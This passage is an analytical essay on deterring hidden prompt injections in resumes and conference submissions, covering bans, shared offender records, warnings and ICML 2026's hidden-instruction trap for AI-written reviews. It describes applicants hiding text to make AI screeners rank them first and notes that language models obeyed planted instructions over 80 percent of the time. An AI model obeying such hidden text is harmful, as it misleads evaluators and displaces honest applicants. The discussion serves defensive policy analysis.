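In their model, the system pairs players at random in each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both try to exploit each other, each gets 0. Everyone can see the history attached to each name. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

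If people have to keep their names, almost everyone cooperates, because players can refuse to cooperate for a round with anyone who has just misbehaved. If new names are free, a cheat can exploit someone, change his name and look like an innocent newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after a single offense, but then one malicious person or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for the whole community.

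Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established players take advantage of them at first, so a player loses a lot by giving up a good name. This mostly hurts genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does significantly better. If a fraction α of the players leave each round, players lose on average α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would give them, which is about 5 percent when a tenth leave.

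They also considered charging an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people who are poor. They preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonym. An intermediary verifies each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per community, using encryption that hides which pseudonym it certified. This might suit conferences with anonymous review, because organizers could permanently ban a pseudonym without learning whose it was.

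A banned job applicant can get a new email address in a minute, but changing names is harder because it would cut the applicant off from their degree and references. An employer that bans only the email address will miss applicants who return with a new one, while banning the name may exclude other people who share it. The employer needs to match several details and have a person resolve doubtful cases.

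Researchers with a long publication record would lose a lot by abandoning their names, while someone who has never published would lose little. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires every author to have a profile on OpenReview, the platform that handles its submissions, and moderators may take up to two weeks to approve a profile created without an institutional email address.

ICLR has also limited each author to one submission on which no author has published at a major conference in the field. The organizers meant the rule to protect reviewers' time, but it works much like dues for newcomers. About 20 percent of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. Reviewers accepted these papers at about half the usual rate, although the organizers say many were excellent. A newcomer with two excellent papers now has to hold one back. The organizers admit that experienced researchers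 may now offer to put their names on papers they didn't work on. Someone banned under his own name could use the same loophole.

### People who won't be back

A ban does not deter someone who never intended to return. For a student submitting one paper before leaving research, F is zero however long the ban lasts. Such people are common. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38 percent of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record, and among papers that supplied no reviewer, most authors were submitting only one paper.

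ACL Rolling Review's new policy also contains a partial answer, though its purpose is to find enough reviewers. Since October 2026, each submission has had to name a qualified person who will review other papers and vouch that this one is good enough to consider. That person doesn't have to be an author. Papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. ACL Rolling Review says it may ban accounts that repeatedly endorse low-quality work.

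A newcomer with no reputation to lose therefore needs someone with a reputation to vouch for them. That person has a reason to check the file for hidden prompts, because their own reputation is at stake. But a talented student who knows nobody in the field may end up in the lottery.

Employers could ask for a reference in the same way, but that would favor people with connections. For most one-time applicants, it makes more sense to improve detection and remove the text before scoring.

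### Sharing the names of offenders

An applicant banned by one employer can usually apply to another. If the weak candidate would spread his ten later applications evenly over 20 similar employers, he loses half an application on average when one of them bans him. F is then 0.025, and the detection probability needed to deter him rises from 8 to 40 percent. If all 20 employers honor the ban, the probability needed falls back to 8 percent.

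The economists Sugaya and Wolitzky have shown that groups containing a few people who never cooperate can sustain cooperation at much larger sizes if members can talk when they meet. Making everyone's identity visible doesn't help much on its own, because in a large group most members will never have met the person in front of them. Roughly, if people care about their next 100 encounters, cooperation without talk breaks down in groups far larger than 100², or 10,000. With talk, the limit grows exponentially with the number of future encounters people care about.

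Conferences have started to share information about offenders. ICML can share its list with other venues, but the rules that allow this set no date for removing a name. They also don't specify whether the list includes co-authors who didn't know about a hidden prompt.

ACM keeps its records of violations in a central database, according to SIGCHI, its group for research on human-computer interaction. SIGCHI warns that penalties can extend across many ACM activities and that some last for life. A ban from OpenReview can have an even wider effect because several conferences use the platform. OpenReview banned a user who had exploited its software during ICLR's 2026 review process.

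Sharing records multiplies the effect of a ban on innocent people as much as on cheats, so it matters what goes into them. ACM has resolved 183 of the complaints it received in its 2017 to 2025 financial years, and it found no violation in 68 of them (37 percent). A shared list of everyone under investigation would have wrongly included more than a third of those people. The cases took 7.7 months on average, by which time most conferences would have made their decisions.

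A shared record should contain only findings that a person has confirmed and the accused has had a chance to contest. It should include the hidden text itself, so that another evaluator can judge whether it was an invented degree or the word "Python". It should also name the detector, because if two conferences run the same software on the same file, their findings amount to one piece of evidence, which a third conference might otherwise count as two.

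### When the culprit is the best candidate

All these calculations assume that the evaluator carries out its threat. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume it too, since the firm in their model commits to its checking policy in advance. But a manager who catches an outstanding engineer will be tempted to make an exception, because the attempt has already happened and rejecting her won't undo it.

Exceptions weaken deterrence in proportion to how often they are made. If the employer forgives half the people it catches and lets them keep what they gained, it has to catch about 17 percent of attempts, rather than 8 percent, to deter the weak candidate. Exceptions for the best candidates are worse, because strong applicants will learn that the rule doesn't apply to them. They may then make attempts more often than weak ones, which would make an attempt a sign of strength and bear out the employer's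 reason for the exceptions, that cheats are sometimes brilliant.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained why somebody might carry out a threat at an immediate loss. The standard example is a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market does. In the last town it will surely share the market, since no later competitor is watching. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the store will share the market there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town.

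The result changes if competitors think there is a small chance that this store always fights. If it gave in once, they would know that it doesn't, so even an ordinary store fights in the early towns to keep them uncertain.

A manager can build the same kind of reputation. Suppose each tempted applicant holds back if he thinks the manager is at least 50 percent likely to reject him. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the threat deters an applicant if he thinks the chance that the manager never makes exceptions is higher than 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of tempted applicants left, including him. That threshold is 50 percent for the last applicant and less than a tenth of a percent for the first of ten.

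But this works only if future applicants can see what happened to earlier ones. Hiring decisions are private, so a manager who makes an exception loses little reputation, and one who rejects a strong candidate gains little. A small company filling a single vacancy has no later applicants to influence. The theory also assumes that onlookers know why an employer made its decision. If an employer hires someone after finding hidden text in her application, they may not know whether it has become more lenient or accepted her explanation about a template.

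Conferences are better placed to build a reputation for enforcing their rules because they meet every year and can publish what they do. In March 2026, ICML announced that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken the rules on AI that they had agreed to. If a quarter of those papers would otherwise have been accepted, the conference lost around 124 papers by enforcing its rules. Authors considering a hidden prompt now have reason to believe the organizers' threats, although ICML has so far punished only reviewers on this scale.

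Employers that can't build a reputation need a fixed rule, preferably one that someone other than the hiring manager applies. For example, the recruiting department could set the penalty without seeing the applicant's test scores. Similarly, at ACM a standing committee investigates complaints, and the full publications board decides the most serious ones.

A fixed rule can still allow for circumstances. ACM adjusts penalties when there is good reason, and it treated one researcher more leniently partly because its own definition of a conflict of interest was unusually strict. That exception was based on what the researcher did and knew. Other applicants will exploit an exception for talent, which depends instead on how much the evaluator wants the person.

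### Lifetime bans and second chances

The case for a lifetime ban is strongest when someone has cheated repeatedly, has a lot to gain and is hard to catch. The citation scheme that ran for years and involved over 100 papers fits that description, but even then ACM set a distant end date for the ban.

The case for a lifetime ban is weak when someone has hidden a prompt for the first time. Many applicants give the distant future so little weight that making a ban permanent does little more to deter them, while the harm to people banned by mistake grows each year. A lifetime ban also gives the person a strong reason to come back under another name, since he has no further penalty to fear. If he can return under his own name after a year, he may prefer to wait.

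Most people probably don't need a severe threat. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a 2026 discussion on a mailing list for computer scientists, one contributor remembered how hard a single rejection had hit them as a student. The contributor was sure that rejecting the paper would make the vast majority careful about AI, and would reserve bans for people who should know better or who do it again.

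Deciding what should happen when a ban ends is harder. Having served a ban is poor evidence of reform, since someone who can't submit anything has no chance to cheat or to resist the temptation. Later submissions are slightly better evidence. In the earlier example with invented figures, an attempt raised from 10 to 40 percent the chance that an applicant would falsify records at work. With those figures, 20 clean resumes in a row would lower that chance only to about 25 percent, even with perfect detection. An applicant may also behave well only because he knows he is being watched.

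An evaluator that isn't convinced a banned candidate has reformed can check his files more carefully. If a person opens every submission he makes for the next two years and catches at least half of any attempts, a weak candidate has nothing to gain from trying again, even without another ban. This takes a few minutes per file, and few candidates will need it. The arXiv rule leaves the checking to other venues, which is less work for arXiv but makes the author dependent on their reviewers.

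Reinstatement also has to cover the shared record. If a conference lifts a ban after two years but leaves the name on a list that other organizers consult, the person may remain banned elsewhere. The entry should expire with the ban, or at least show when the ban ended.

People who were innocent all along need a different remedy, and they may need it years later. ACM allows 30 days to appeal, normally requires new information, and treats the result as final. Those rules are workable for a one-year ban. But an applicant might discover after three years that a resume service had hidden the same list of skills in hundreds of clients' files, including hers. If her ban is permanent, she should be able to present that evidence at any time to the people who imposed it.

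## Effects on people who never tried to cheat

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer interviews ten. Two applicants, 1 percent of the total, hide text that gets them interviews they wouldn't otherwise have had, and so take a fifth of the interviews. The average honest applicant loses little, since her chance of an interview falls from about 5 percent to 4. Almost all the harm falls on the two people who would have come ninth and tenth, who will never learn that they lost their interviews to cheating.

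Neutralizing hidden text protects those two people only when the employer finds it. If the employer finds 71 of every 100 attempts, the other 29 can still displace honest applicants. A penalty that discourages most of the 100 also protects honest applicants from attempts the employer would have missed.

Penalizing manipulation also benefits honest people because they don't have to join in to keep up. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, describe students who pay for test preparation that raises their scores without making them better students. A university that knows this raises its cutoff, so students who were already qualified have to pay for preparation too. In one example, scores run from 1 to 100, everyone with at least 50 is qualified, and each added point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. Nobody buys three points, because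 they would cost as much as acceptance is worth, so a cutoff of 52 admits exactly the qualified people. But a student whose true score is 50 has to spend two thirds of the value of acceptance on points she wouldn't need if nobody gamed the test.

The third benefit is that an evaluator can use information it would otherwise have to ignore. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants hold a certificate that proves they can do the job, but anyone can claim to have one. The employer gains a point for each qualified person it accepts and loses a point for each unqualified one. If everyone claims the certificate, accepting them all would lose 200 points, so the employer accepts nobody. If the employer checks often enough to stop the false claims, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the real holders, it can accept the other 392.

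Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the gain can be this large when a claim is informative, easy to fake and has a ceiling, so that the employer can't demand a higher score. A policy against hidden text provides little of this benefit unless the employer also checks visible claims, because an applicant can invent a certificate in visible text too.

### Fear, lost time and withdrawal

Nobody seems to have measured how many honest applicants worry about being flagged by accident, or what they do about it. A cautious applicant might replace a designed template with a plain one, copy the text of her PDF into a blank document to look for anything strange, and repeat the check whenever she changes the file.

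If that takes ten minutes and an employer has 100,000 applicants a year, the applicants spend almost 17,000 hours cleaning their files. Even if each sends the same file to 20 employers, this employer's share is more than 800 hours. At the rates in the hireEZ study, a recruiter could check every flag by hand in about 120 hours. An employer that promises to have a person check every flag could therefore save applicants far more time than it spends, provided they believe the promise.

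Some honest people may not apply at all, as eventually happens in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model when checks are frequent and penalties harsh. There is no direct evidence of this in hiring. The closest figure comes from Fortune (2026), which reported that about four in ten job candidates had dropped out of hiring rounds that required an AI interview. This shows that applicants will leave over screening they dislike, but an interview is much more unpleasant than a line about hidden text in a job advertisement, so an employer can't use the figure to estimate how many would leave over a penalty.

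Tax audits are a closer comparison. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that audits can dissuade people from claiming benefits they qualify for. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, so even someone who has reported everything correctly may have to wait for money she needs. Similarly, an applicant whose file an employer sets aside for investigation could lose the job because of the delay alone.

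### Who gets flagged by mistake

The known causes of false flags suggest that the people most at risk are those who use decorative templates, free conversion tools or paid resume writers, and blind applicants whose files contain descriptions for screen readers. Someone who scans a paper resume at a library may also get a PDF with an invisible layer of text, which scanning software adds to make the page searchable. People who know little about computers are the least likely to find hidden text in their files.

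These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has measured false flags for any of these groups. Zhang and colleagues break down all flags by region, without separating the mistaken ones. In the resumes from the matching product, the layout detector flagged 1.29 percent of applicants in Asia, 1.23 percent in Europe and 1.01 percent in North America.

Applicants in Asia may hide text more often, or the detector may make more mistakes with their files. If 14 percent of the North American flags are wrong, as in the study overall, then 0.87 percent of North American resumes contain attempts and 0.14 percent are false alarms. If attempts were equally common in Asia, 0.42 percent of resumes there would have to be false alarms, three times the North American rate. The published figures fit either explanation. Arts and design had one of the highest flag rates of any job function. That might also reflect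 more cheating, or only more decorative text, but the numbers are too small to tell.

Applicants face another risk when employers also screen for AI-written text. Dartmouth warns job seekers that AI-writing detectors are error-prone and biased, especially against non-native English speakers. Detectors of hidden text look at layout, so they don't necessarily share this bias. But a recruiter who sees both kinds of flag under the heading "possible fraud" may not distinguish between them.

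An employer could find out whether its detectors wrongly flag some groups more often than others by checking every flag by hand and comparing the mistakes with the demographic information that many applicants volunteer. The hireEZ comparison of 62,029 resumes produced roughly 154 false flags. A group that made up a fifth of the honest applicants would receive about 31 of them if the detectors flagged all groups at the same rate, and about 51 if they flagged that group twice as often as everyone else. An employer with that many resumes could detect a disparity of this size.

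### When the evaluator raises the bar instead

An evaluator that can't stop manipulation may respond by raising its standard for everyone. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average minimum cost for a qualified person to reach the pass mark. In their model, an institution that accounts for gaming becomes more accurate by raising the pass mark. They prove that any such gain in accuracy also increases the social burden.

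Raising a threshold to guard against gaming can burden some honest people more than others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Lenders typically require a score of 58 for their best rates. If two reliable borrowers who have not gamed their scores have a 62 and a 54, the first already qualifies and the second needs four more points. If a lender raises the threshold to 66, the first needs four more points and the second needs 12, so the difference in what they need doubles from four points to eight.

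The same could happen to a job applicant who writes in her second language. Grammar mistakes may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker's application but not in hers, and a higher pass mark makes them more likely to get her rejected.

This research is at least as much evidence for penalties as against them, because an employer that can deter hidden text, or reliably remove it, has less reason to raise the passing score for everyone.

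*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when one group can fake more easily than another. In the earlier example, a pass mark of 70 kept out everyone with a true score below 50, because nobody would fake more than 20 points. If faking is twice as hard for a second group, its members stop at 10 points, so a mark of 70 also excludes members with true scores between 50 and 60. Lowering the mark to 60 admits them, but it also admits unqualified members of the first group with true scores between 40 and 50. At any mark between 60 and 70, the employer makes both mistakes, and both favor the group that fakes more easily.

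In Hu and colleagues' main example, the two groups differ in their access to test preparation. Hiding text costs almost nothing, so whether applicants do it probably depends more on scruples than on money. An applicant who would never hide text adds no points to her score, so she is worse off than either group when the employer raises the passing mark.

Helping the disadvantaged group to fake can backfire. Suppose the employer has set the mark at 60 and then pays half of the second group's faking costs, so that its members can also add 20 points. The employer can now raise the mark to 70 and accept exactly the qualified people. A woman in the second group whose true score is 55 used to need five points. Each cost a tenth of what the job is worth to her, so she spent half its value. She now needs 15 points at half the price, which costs her three quarters of its value. The first group also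 has to fake more. If the subsidy is cheap enough, only the employer is better off. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can have this effect, which gives employers a reason to try preventing faking before they subsidize it.

### Deciding which violations to look for

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, yet it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Elzayn and colleagues reached that estimate by inferring race from names and neighborhoods in about 148 million tax returns, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The gap was nearly as large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

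Among those claimants, much of the gap arose because the IRS chose to focus on people who claimed too much in refundable credits, which can pay out more than a person owes in tax. The claimants who underpaid the most had hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other policies. If the IRS had tried to find as much unpaid tax as possible, it would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than the others. It would also have found more unpaid tax, although each audit would have cost more.

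An employer makes a similar choice when it looks only for hidden text, which software can easily find. An applicant who invents two years of management experience in visible text may deceive the employer more seriously, but someone has to make a phone call to find out. If people with expensive coaches exaggerate visibly while others paste in white text from a TikTok video, the penalty will fall mainly on the second group. There is no proof that applicants divide this way, and the hireEZ data are slight evidence against it, since people with master's degrees had higher flag rates than those with bachelor's degrees.

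The comparison has a limit, because an audit only checks whether someone owes money, and many of the people the IRS audits do. The IRS conducts about 70 percent of its audits by mail and generally disallows the claim if it gets no reply by the deadline. Low-income households can have particular trouble understanding the letter and finding the documents. Similarly, an employer that emails applicants about hidden text should expect some honest people not to answer in time, and it shouldn't treat their silence as a confession.

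### Does everyone do it?

Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) is the source of the widely repeated figure that 41 percent of American job seekers have used hidden prompts. Greenhouse surveyed 4,136 people in four countries, including 1,200 job seekers in the United States. Of these job seekers, 41 percent admitted to "using prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", and 52 percent of the others said they were considering it. The rate was 65 percent among those in IT, according to Paoli (2025), in *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*. Greenhouse's announcement doesn't include the wording of the question, how the company found its respondents or when it asked them.

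Yet Greenhouse had found white text in only 1 percent of the resumes in its own system, which handles about 300 million a year, according to Entrepreneur. The hireEZ study found about the same rate. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because a random sample of 1,200 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The figures measure different things. The survey counts people who have ever used hidden text, while the other two count resumes that contain it. Both could be right if the 41 percent hid text in only one of every 40 resumes they sent, but that seems unlikely, since most people reuse their files. Even if the detectors missed so many attempts that the true rate was 4 percent of resumes, those people would have hidden text in only one resume in ten.

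More likely, many respondents understood the question differently. The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*, a post on a careers blog, suggests that some confused hidden prompts with ordinary keyword optimization and that others exaggerated. It also points out that Greenhouse sells software for detecting hidden text. Another result from the survey also suggests that respondents read the questions broadly. Of the American job seekers, 36 percent said they had used AI to change their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, a figure that may include people who only blurred the room behind them.

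Reports of rapid growth can also mislead. Kingery writes that the number of resumes with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But over roughly the same period, their share in hireEZ's matching product fell from about 1.5 to 1 percent. Both can be true only if the total number of resumes grew about tenfold. In the applicant-tracking systems, the share peaked at around 1.2 percent in 2024 and had fallen to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025, when Greenhouse published its survey.

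An exaggerated estimate of the cheating rate harms honest applicants. A woman competing against nine others who believed the rate was 41 percent would expect almost four of them to be cheating, and might conclude that honesty is foolish. If the rate is actually 1 percent, there is a 91 percent chance that none of the nine is cheating.

A recruiter's belief about how many applicants cheat also affects how they treat a flag. In the hireEZ comparison, 18 percent of the people flagged by either detector were honest. A recruiter who believed that 41 percent of applicants cheat would expect the same detectors to be wrong about fewer than one in 250 flagged people, and would see little point in checking the flags.

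### Do traps damage trust?

When conference organizers hide prompts in papers to catch reviewers using AI, they also affect many reviewers who follow the rules. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who mistook the NeurIPS organizers' prompt for one the authors had written, objected on LinkedIn that nobody builds a healthy reviewing culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects", The Transmitter reports. Sara Atito, who found the prompt in her own paper, thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are the most visible part of a process with bigger problems.

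Nihar Shah, who led the similar effort at ICML, says researchers expressed "overwhelming support" for it. He has worked on conference reviewing for years and says he has hardly seen such strong support for anything. He thinks this is because authors are tired of reviewers who paste in AI-written reviews without any effort.

Shah was defending his own project, and Auer had been caught by a trap, so neither is a neutral judge of what researchers think. Both may still be right, because most researchers are authors as well as reviewers, and someone can dislike being tested while being glad that the people judging her paper are tested. Conferences could learn more by anonymously surveying people about both roles and checking whether reviewers who broke no rules are less willing to return the next year.

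The trap has very little effect on an honest reviewer, since someone who reads the paper and writes her own review won't trigger it. The more serious harm is that authors may be blamed for the organizers' text, which a warning to reviewers would largely prevent. Auer's broader complaint is harder to answer, because a warning would also remind every reviewer that the organizers don't fully trust them.

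Traps in hiring could do more damage. Some employers now hide instructions in job advertisements to identify AI-written applications, according to The Interview Guys. But three in four American job seekers in Greenhouse's survey use AI, and many employers allow it. A blind applicant's screen reader may also read the hidden instruction aloud, and she could follow it, thinking it was part of the application.

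### Does opaque screening excuse the attempts?

Some people in the hiring industry blame the attempts on employers' secrecy. According to People Matters, Sarah Franklin, who runs the HR software company Lattice, said many candidates see recruitment as a "black box", which encourages them to experiment. Paddy Lambros, who runs an AI career service, told Paoli that candidates have felt short-changed by recruitment for years. Even among recruiters, 8 percent in Greenhouse's survey had no idea what their algorithms prioritize, and only 21 percent were very confident that the software wasn't rejecting qualified candidates.

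It is fair to criticize employers for screening applicants with software they don't explain, but that is a weak excuse for hiding a prompt in an application. Honest applicants face the same software and know just as little about it. Hiding a prompt doesn't make the screening clearer or fairer, and if the prompt works, it takes an interview from another applicant.

The history of hidden text in resumes also makes it doubtful that opaque AI is the main cause. In hireEZ's tracking systems, between 0.6 and 0.8 percent of resumes contained hidden text from 2019 to 2023, mostly before employers used language models to screen them, and the rate in late 2025 was in the same range. The spread of AI screening has not produced a lasting rise, though secrecy may still have contributed, because the older keyword software was opaque too.

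Not knowing how the software evaluates resumes excuses some attempts more than others. The army logistics officer whose resume uses military terms might hide civilian keywords because she can't tell whether the software will recognize her experience. If the employer told applicants which skills the software screens for, she could list hers in visible text. That information wouldn't help an applicant who hides an instruction to rank him first, because he isn't trying to explain his qualifications.

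## Announcing the policy and testing whether it deters

An applicant is deterred by the penalty he expects, which may be very different from the one the employer imposes. The detection probability p and the extra loss F in the deterrence formula should therefore be his own guesses. If he has never heard that the employer looks for hidden text, he will put p at zero, and the trick will seem worthwhile however severe the real penalty is.

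Suppose 100 applicants would hide text if they saw no risk in it, and the employer catches one attempt in five. If 30 of them read about the penalty and believe it, the other 70 try, and the employer penalizes 14. If 90 read about it and believe it, only 10 try, and the employer penalizes two. Better publicity prevents 60 attempts and spares 12 people a penalty, without any change to the detector or the rule.

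Applicants who are caught can also spread word of the policy, but only if they know why they were rejected. An applicant who gets a form rejection will probably blame the competition and send the same file to another employer.

### What to disclose

An employer should publish what it forbids, the penalty, how long any ban lasts, and how people it catches can explain themselves. For its 2026 conference, ICML gave reviewers lists of permitted and forbidden uses of AI and warned that breaking the rules could get their own papers rejected. The reviewing website then repeated the rule on every paper a reviewer opened, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Job applicants should likewise see the notice on the page where they upload their resumes.

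Whether to disclose the detector is a harder question. The NeurIPS organizers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss their hidden prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention." Zhang and colleagues released the code for both of their resume detectors, arguing that outside scrutiny makes defenses stronger. Published code lets other people measure a detector's mistakes, but it also lets an applicant adjust his hidden text until the file passes. For example, he could see that one of the layout rules checks for type smaller than 4 points. An employer could publish the method and keep its own settings private.

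The employer could also show every applicant the text its software extracts from his file before he submits it. Someone whose template contains a leftover line of white text can then delete it, and someone who added the line himself learns that the employer can read it. A notice beside this preview might read: "We compare the page you see with the text our software reads. If they differ, a person will look at your file and ask you to explain. If you hid text to influence the result, we will reject this application and won't accept another for a year."

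The notice shouldn't include an example of a hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in hidden text in 2024, and an employer has no reason to add to that publicity.

### What warnings do to job applicants

Psychologists have spent decades studying a similar problem, the tendency of many job applicants to exaggerate on personality tests. In an early field experiment, Kluger and Colella (1993), in *Beyond the Mean Bias*, randomly warned 214 of 429 applicants for a nurse's assistant job against faking. The warning made answers less extreme on average when the desirable answer was obvious, but it didn't change the average answer on the other questions.

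Researchers usually report the effect of a warning as d, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. By 2003, the average d across the few existing studies was 0.23, which is small. An experiment that year compared three kinds of warning and found an effect when people were told both that the test could identify faking and what would happen to fakers.

The newest review, *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat more encouraging. It pooled 34 results and found an effect size (d) of 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of warned people would score below the unwarned average, compared with 50 percent if the warning did nothing. Warnings aimed at people's ability, motivation and opportunity to fake did slightly better, at 0.36. But warnings worked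 least well in real recruitment, and Moon and colleagues caution that every type will fail in some settings.

Another approach is to warn people in the middle of the test. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Efficacy of a New Procedure for Reducing Faking*, had a computer flag likely fakers early on, warn them and let them reconsider. They first tried this on 157 applicants for ten jobs at a Chinese university, but the computer warned everyone it flagged, which left no unwarned group for comparison. They then randomly assigned the warnings in a second study of 386 students applying to a popular student organization. They judged the procedure promising but saw several practical problems. NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012) describes an organization that added a similar pop-up warning after a year of testing. Blatantly extreme answers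 then became less common by the end of the test.

An upload page could do the same by alerting an applicant as soon as it detects hidden text. But he could then test the trick without risking a penalty. He could delete the text if an alert appeared, and he would know that the employer's software had missed it if none did. A preview of the extracted text avoids this problem because it looks the same whether or not the software has detected anything.

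The wording of a warning also seems to matter. In a Canadian exercise, military trainees acted as applicants after reading different warnings. Those told that recruiters would call their references and make them defend individual answers gave an average of 7.9 extreme answers. The average was 12.4 for those told that their behavior in training would expose them, and 11.7 for those who read a moral appeal. It was 11.3 for a standard warning about verification and disqualification, which wasn't reliably different from 7.9. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to each warning, so differences between classes may explain some of the gap. Still, employers should probably describe how they will check answers and leave out moral appeals.

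These studies don't show how many people a warning would stop from hiding text. The threat of detection is more believable for hidden text, because white text is either in the file or not. Exaggerating on a personality test is a matter of degree, and nobody can prove that an applicant is less punctual than he says. Lower test scores are also an imperfect measure of honesty. *Warning Against Faking*, a set of three studies, found that a weaker motive to look good did not fully explain the drop in scores after a warning. Some honest people may have become too modest. A drop in hidden text would be easier to interpret, because a warning can't change the amount hidden by people who never hid any.

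### Have applicants become more cautious?

Between 2024 and late 2025, the share of resumes with hidden text in hireEZ's tracking systems fell from about 1.2 to 0.67 percent. It also fell in the matching product, although the number of such resumes rose as applications multiplied. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned about the trick. (Their abstract says that the practice has increased over the past one to two years, which is true only in comparison with 2023 and earlier.)

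The fall in flagged resumes in the tracking systems is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 113,405 resumes were spread evenly over the six and a half years, there would be about 8,700 in each half-year, and the number flagged per half-year would have dropped from about 105 to 58.

The drop could reflect greater caution among applicants or the end of a fad. By late 2025, the rate was back in the range of 2019 to 2023, when few applicants can have worried about detectors. Many people may have tried the trick in 2024 because they saw it online, then stopped when they noticed no benefit. To tell whether fear of a penalty caused the drop, a researcher would need to know which employers had threatened one, and the study doesn't include that information.

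Applicants may instead have become better at hiding text. The trend comes from the layout detector alone, so anyone who learned to evade its rules would not be counted. But when the researchers ran both detectors on resumes from July 2024 to November 2025, the layout detector missed only 41 of about 724 known attempts, or 6 percent. Better hiding could explain the whole fall only if the layout detector was missing about 44 percent of attempts by late 2025. That could have happened only if applicants had found methods that also evade the image detector, or if nearly all the misses came at the very end of the period.

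The pool of applicants may also have changed. Hidden text rates differ too little between education groups to explain much of the drop. Even if people with PhDs had replaced every applicant with a master's degree, the rate in that part of the pool would only have halved. The source of the resumes could matter more, since the tracking systems collect them from job boards, company websites and employee referrals. If half of the resumes in late 2025 came from a new source where only 0.14 percent had hidden text, the overall share would fall from 1.2 to 0.67 percent without anyone changing their behavior. hireEZ could check this by comparing the same employers and sources in both years.

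The study also counts resumes and doesn't show how many people sent them. Suppose AI tools let honest applicants send ten times as many applications, and people who hide text seven times as many. The share of resumes with hidden text would fall from 1.5 to about 1 percent and their number would rise sevenfold, even though nobody had started or stopped hiding text. The falling share and the rising count are therefore equally weak evidence of whether applicants fear getting caught.

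### What happened when ICML enforced its rule

ICML 2026 offers a better test, although it concerns reviewers who used AI. One group of reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, while another could not use it at all. Everyone under the ban had agreed to it, either by choosing it or by saying they would accept either rule.

The organizers enforced the ban by checking reviews for two random phrases that a hidden instruction told any AI to include. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. The organizers estimated that the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews subject to the ban was 0.0001.

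The ICML organizers caught 506 reviewers, who had used AI in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. The other 108 had no paper at stake in this way. Some of those caught wrote to the organizers to accept responsibility. The enforcement also made work for the area chairs, who had done nothing wrong but had to replace the deleted reviews.

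These reviewers broke a rule they had accepted, even though the detection method was public for almost the entire review period. It is unclear whether deterrence failed, because nobody knows how many reviewers would have used AI without the threat, and those caught were probably the least likely to have heard about the method. A reviewer who knew about the hidden instruction could delete it or reword the AI's output. ICML says the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste in a paper and copy out the review.

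Clearer evidence comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule, all of whom would accept either. They ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It classified 48.2 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent under the permissive rule.

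The ban therefore changed what some reviewers did, though Pangram makes mistakes and still found signs of AI in about half of the reviews that should have had none. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from fear of punishment, because some people follow a rule simply because they agreed to it, and no group had a ban but no penalty.

In an anonymous survey that July, which excluded the people ICML had caught, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway. This suggests that ICML caught roughly one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule. If reviewers under the ban wrote about as many reviews each as everyone else, there were around 10,000 of them, and ICML caught 5 percent. If 22.5 percent of the rest also broke the rule, about 26 percent did so in total. The estimate could be well off, since the survey was voluntary and had only 1,486 respondents,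 including reviewers under the other rule and people in other roles.

About 27 percent of papers were accepted, so a one-in-five risk of losing a paper lowered a typical author's chance of acceptance by about five percentage points. A reviewer with several papers to read might have knowingly taken that risk to save time, but most probably had no idea what the risk was. The organizers announced the rejections only after these reviews were in, so their deterrent effect will show up at later conferences. Repeating the anonymous survey would measure that effect better than counting flags, because reviewers who have heard about the hidden instruction may now remove it.

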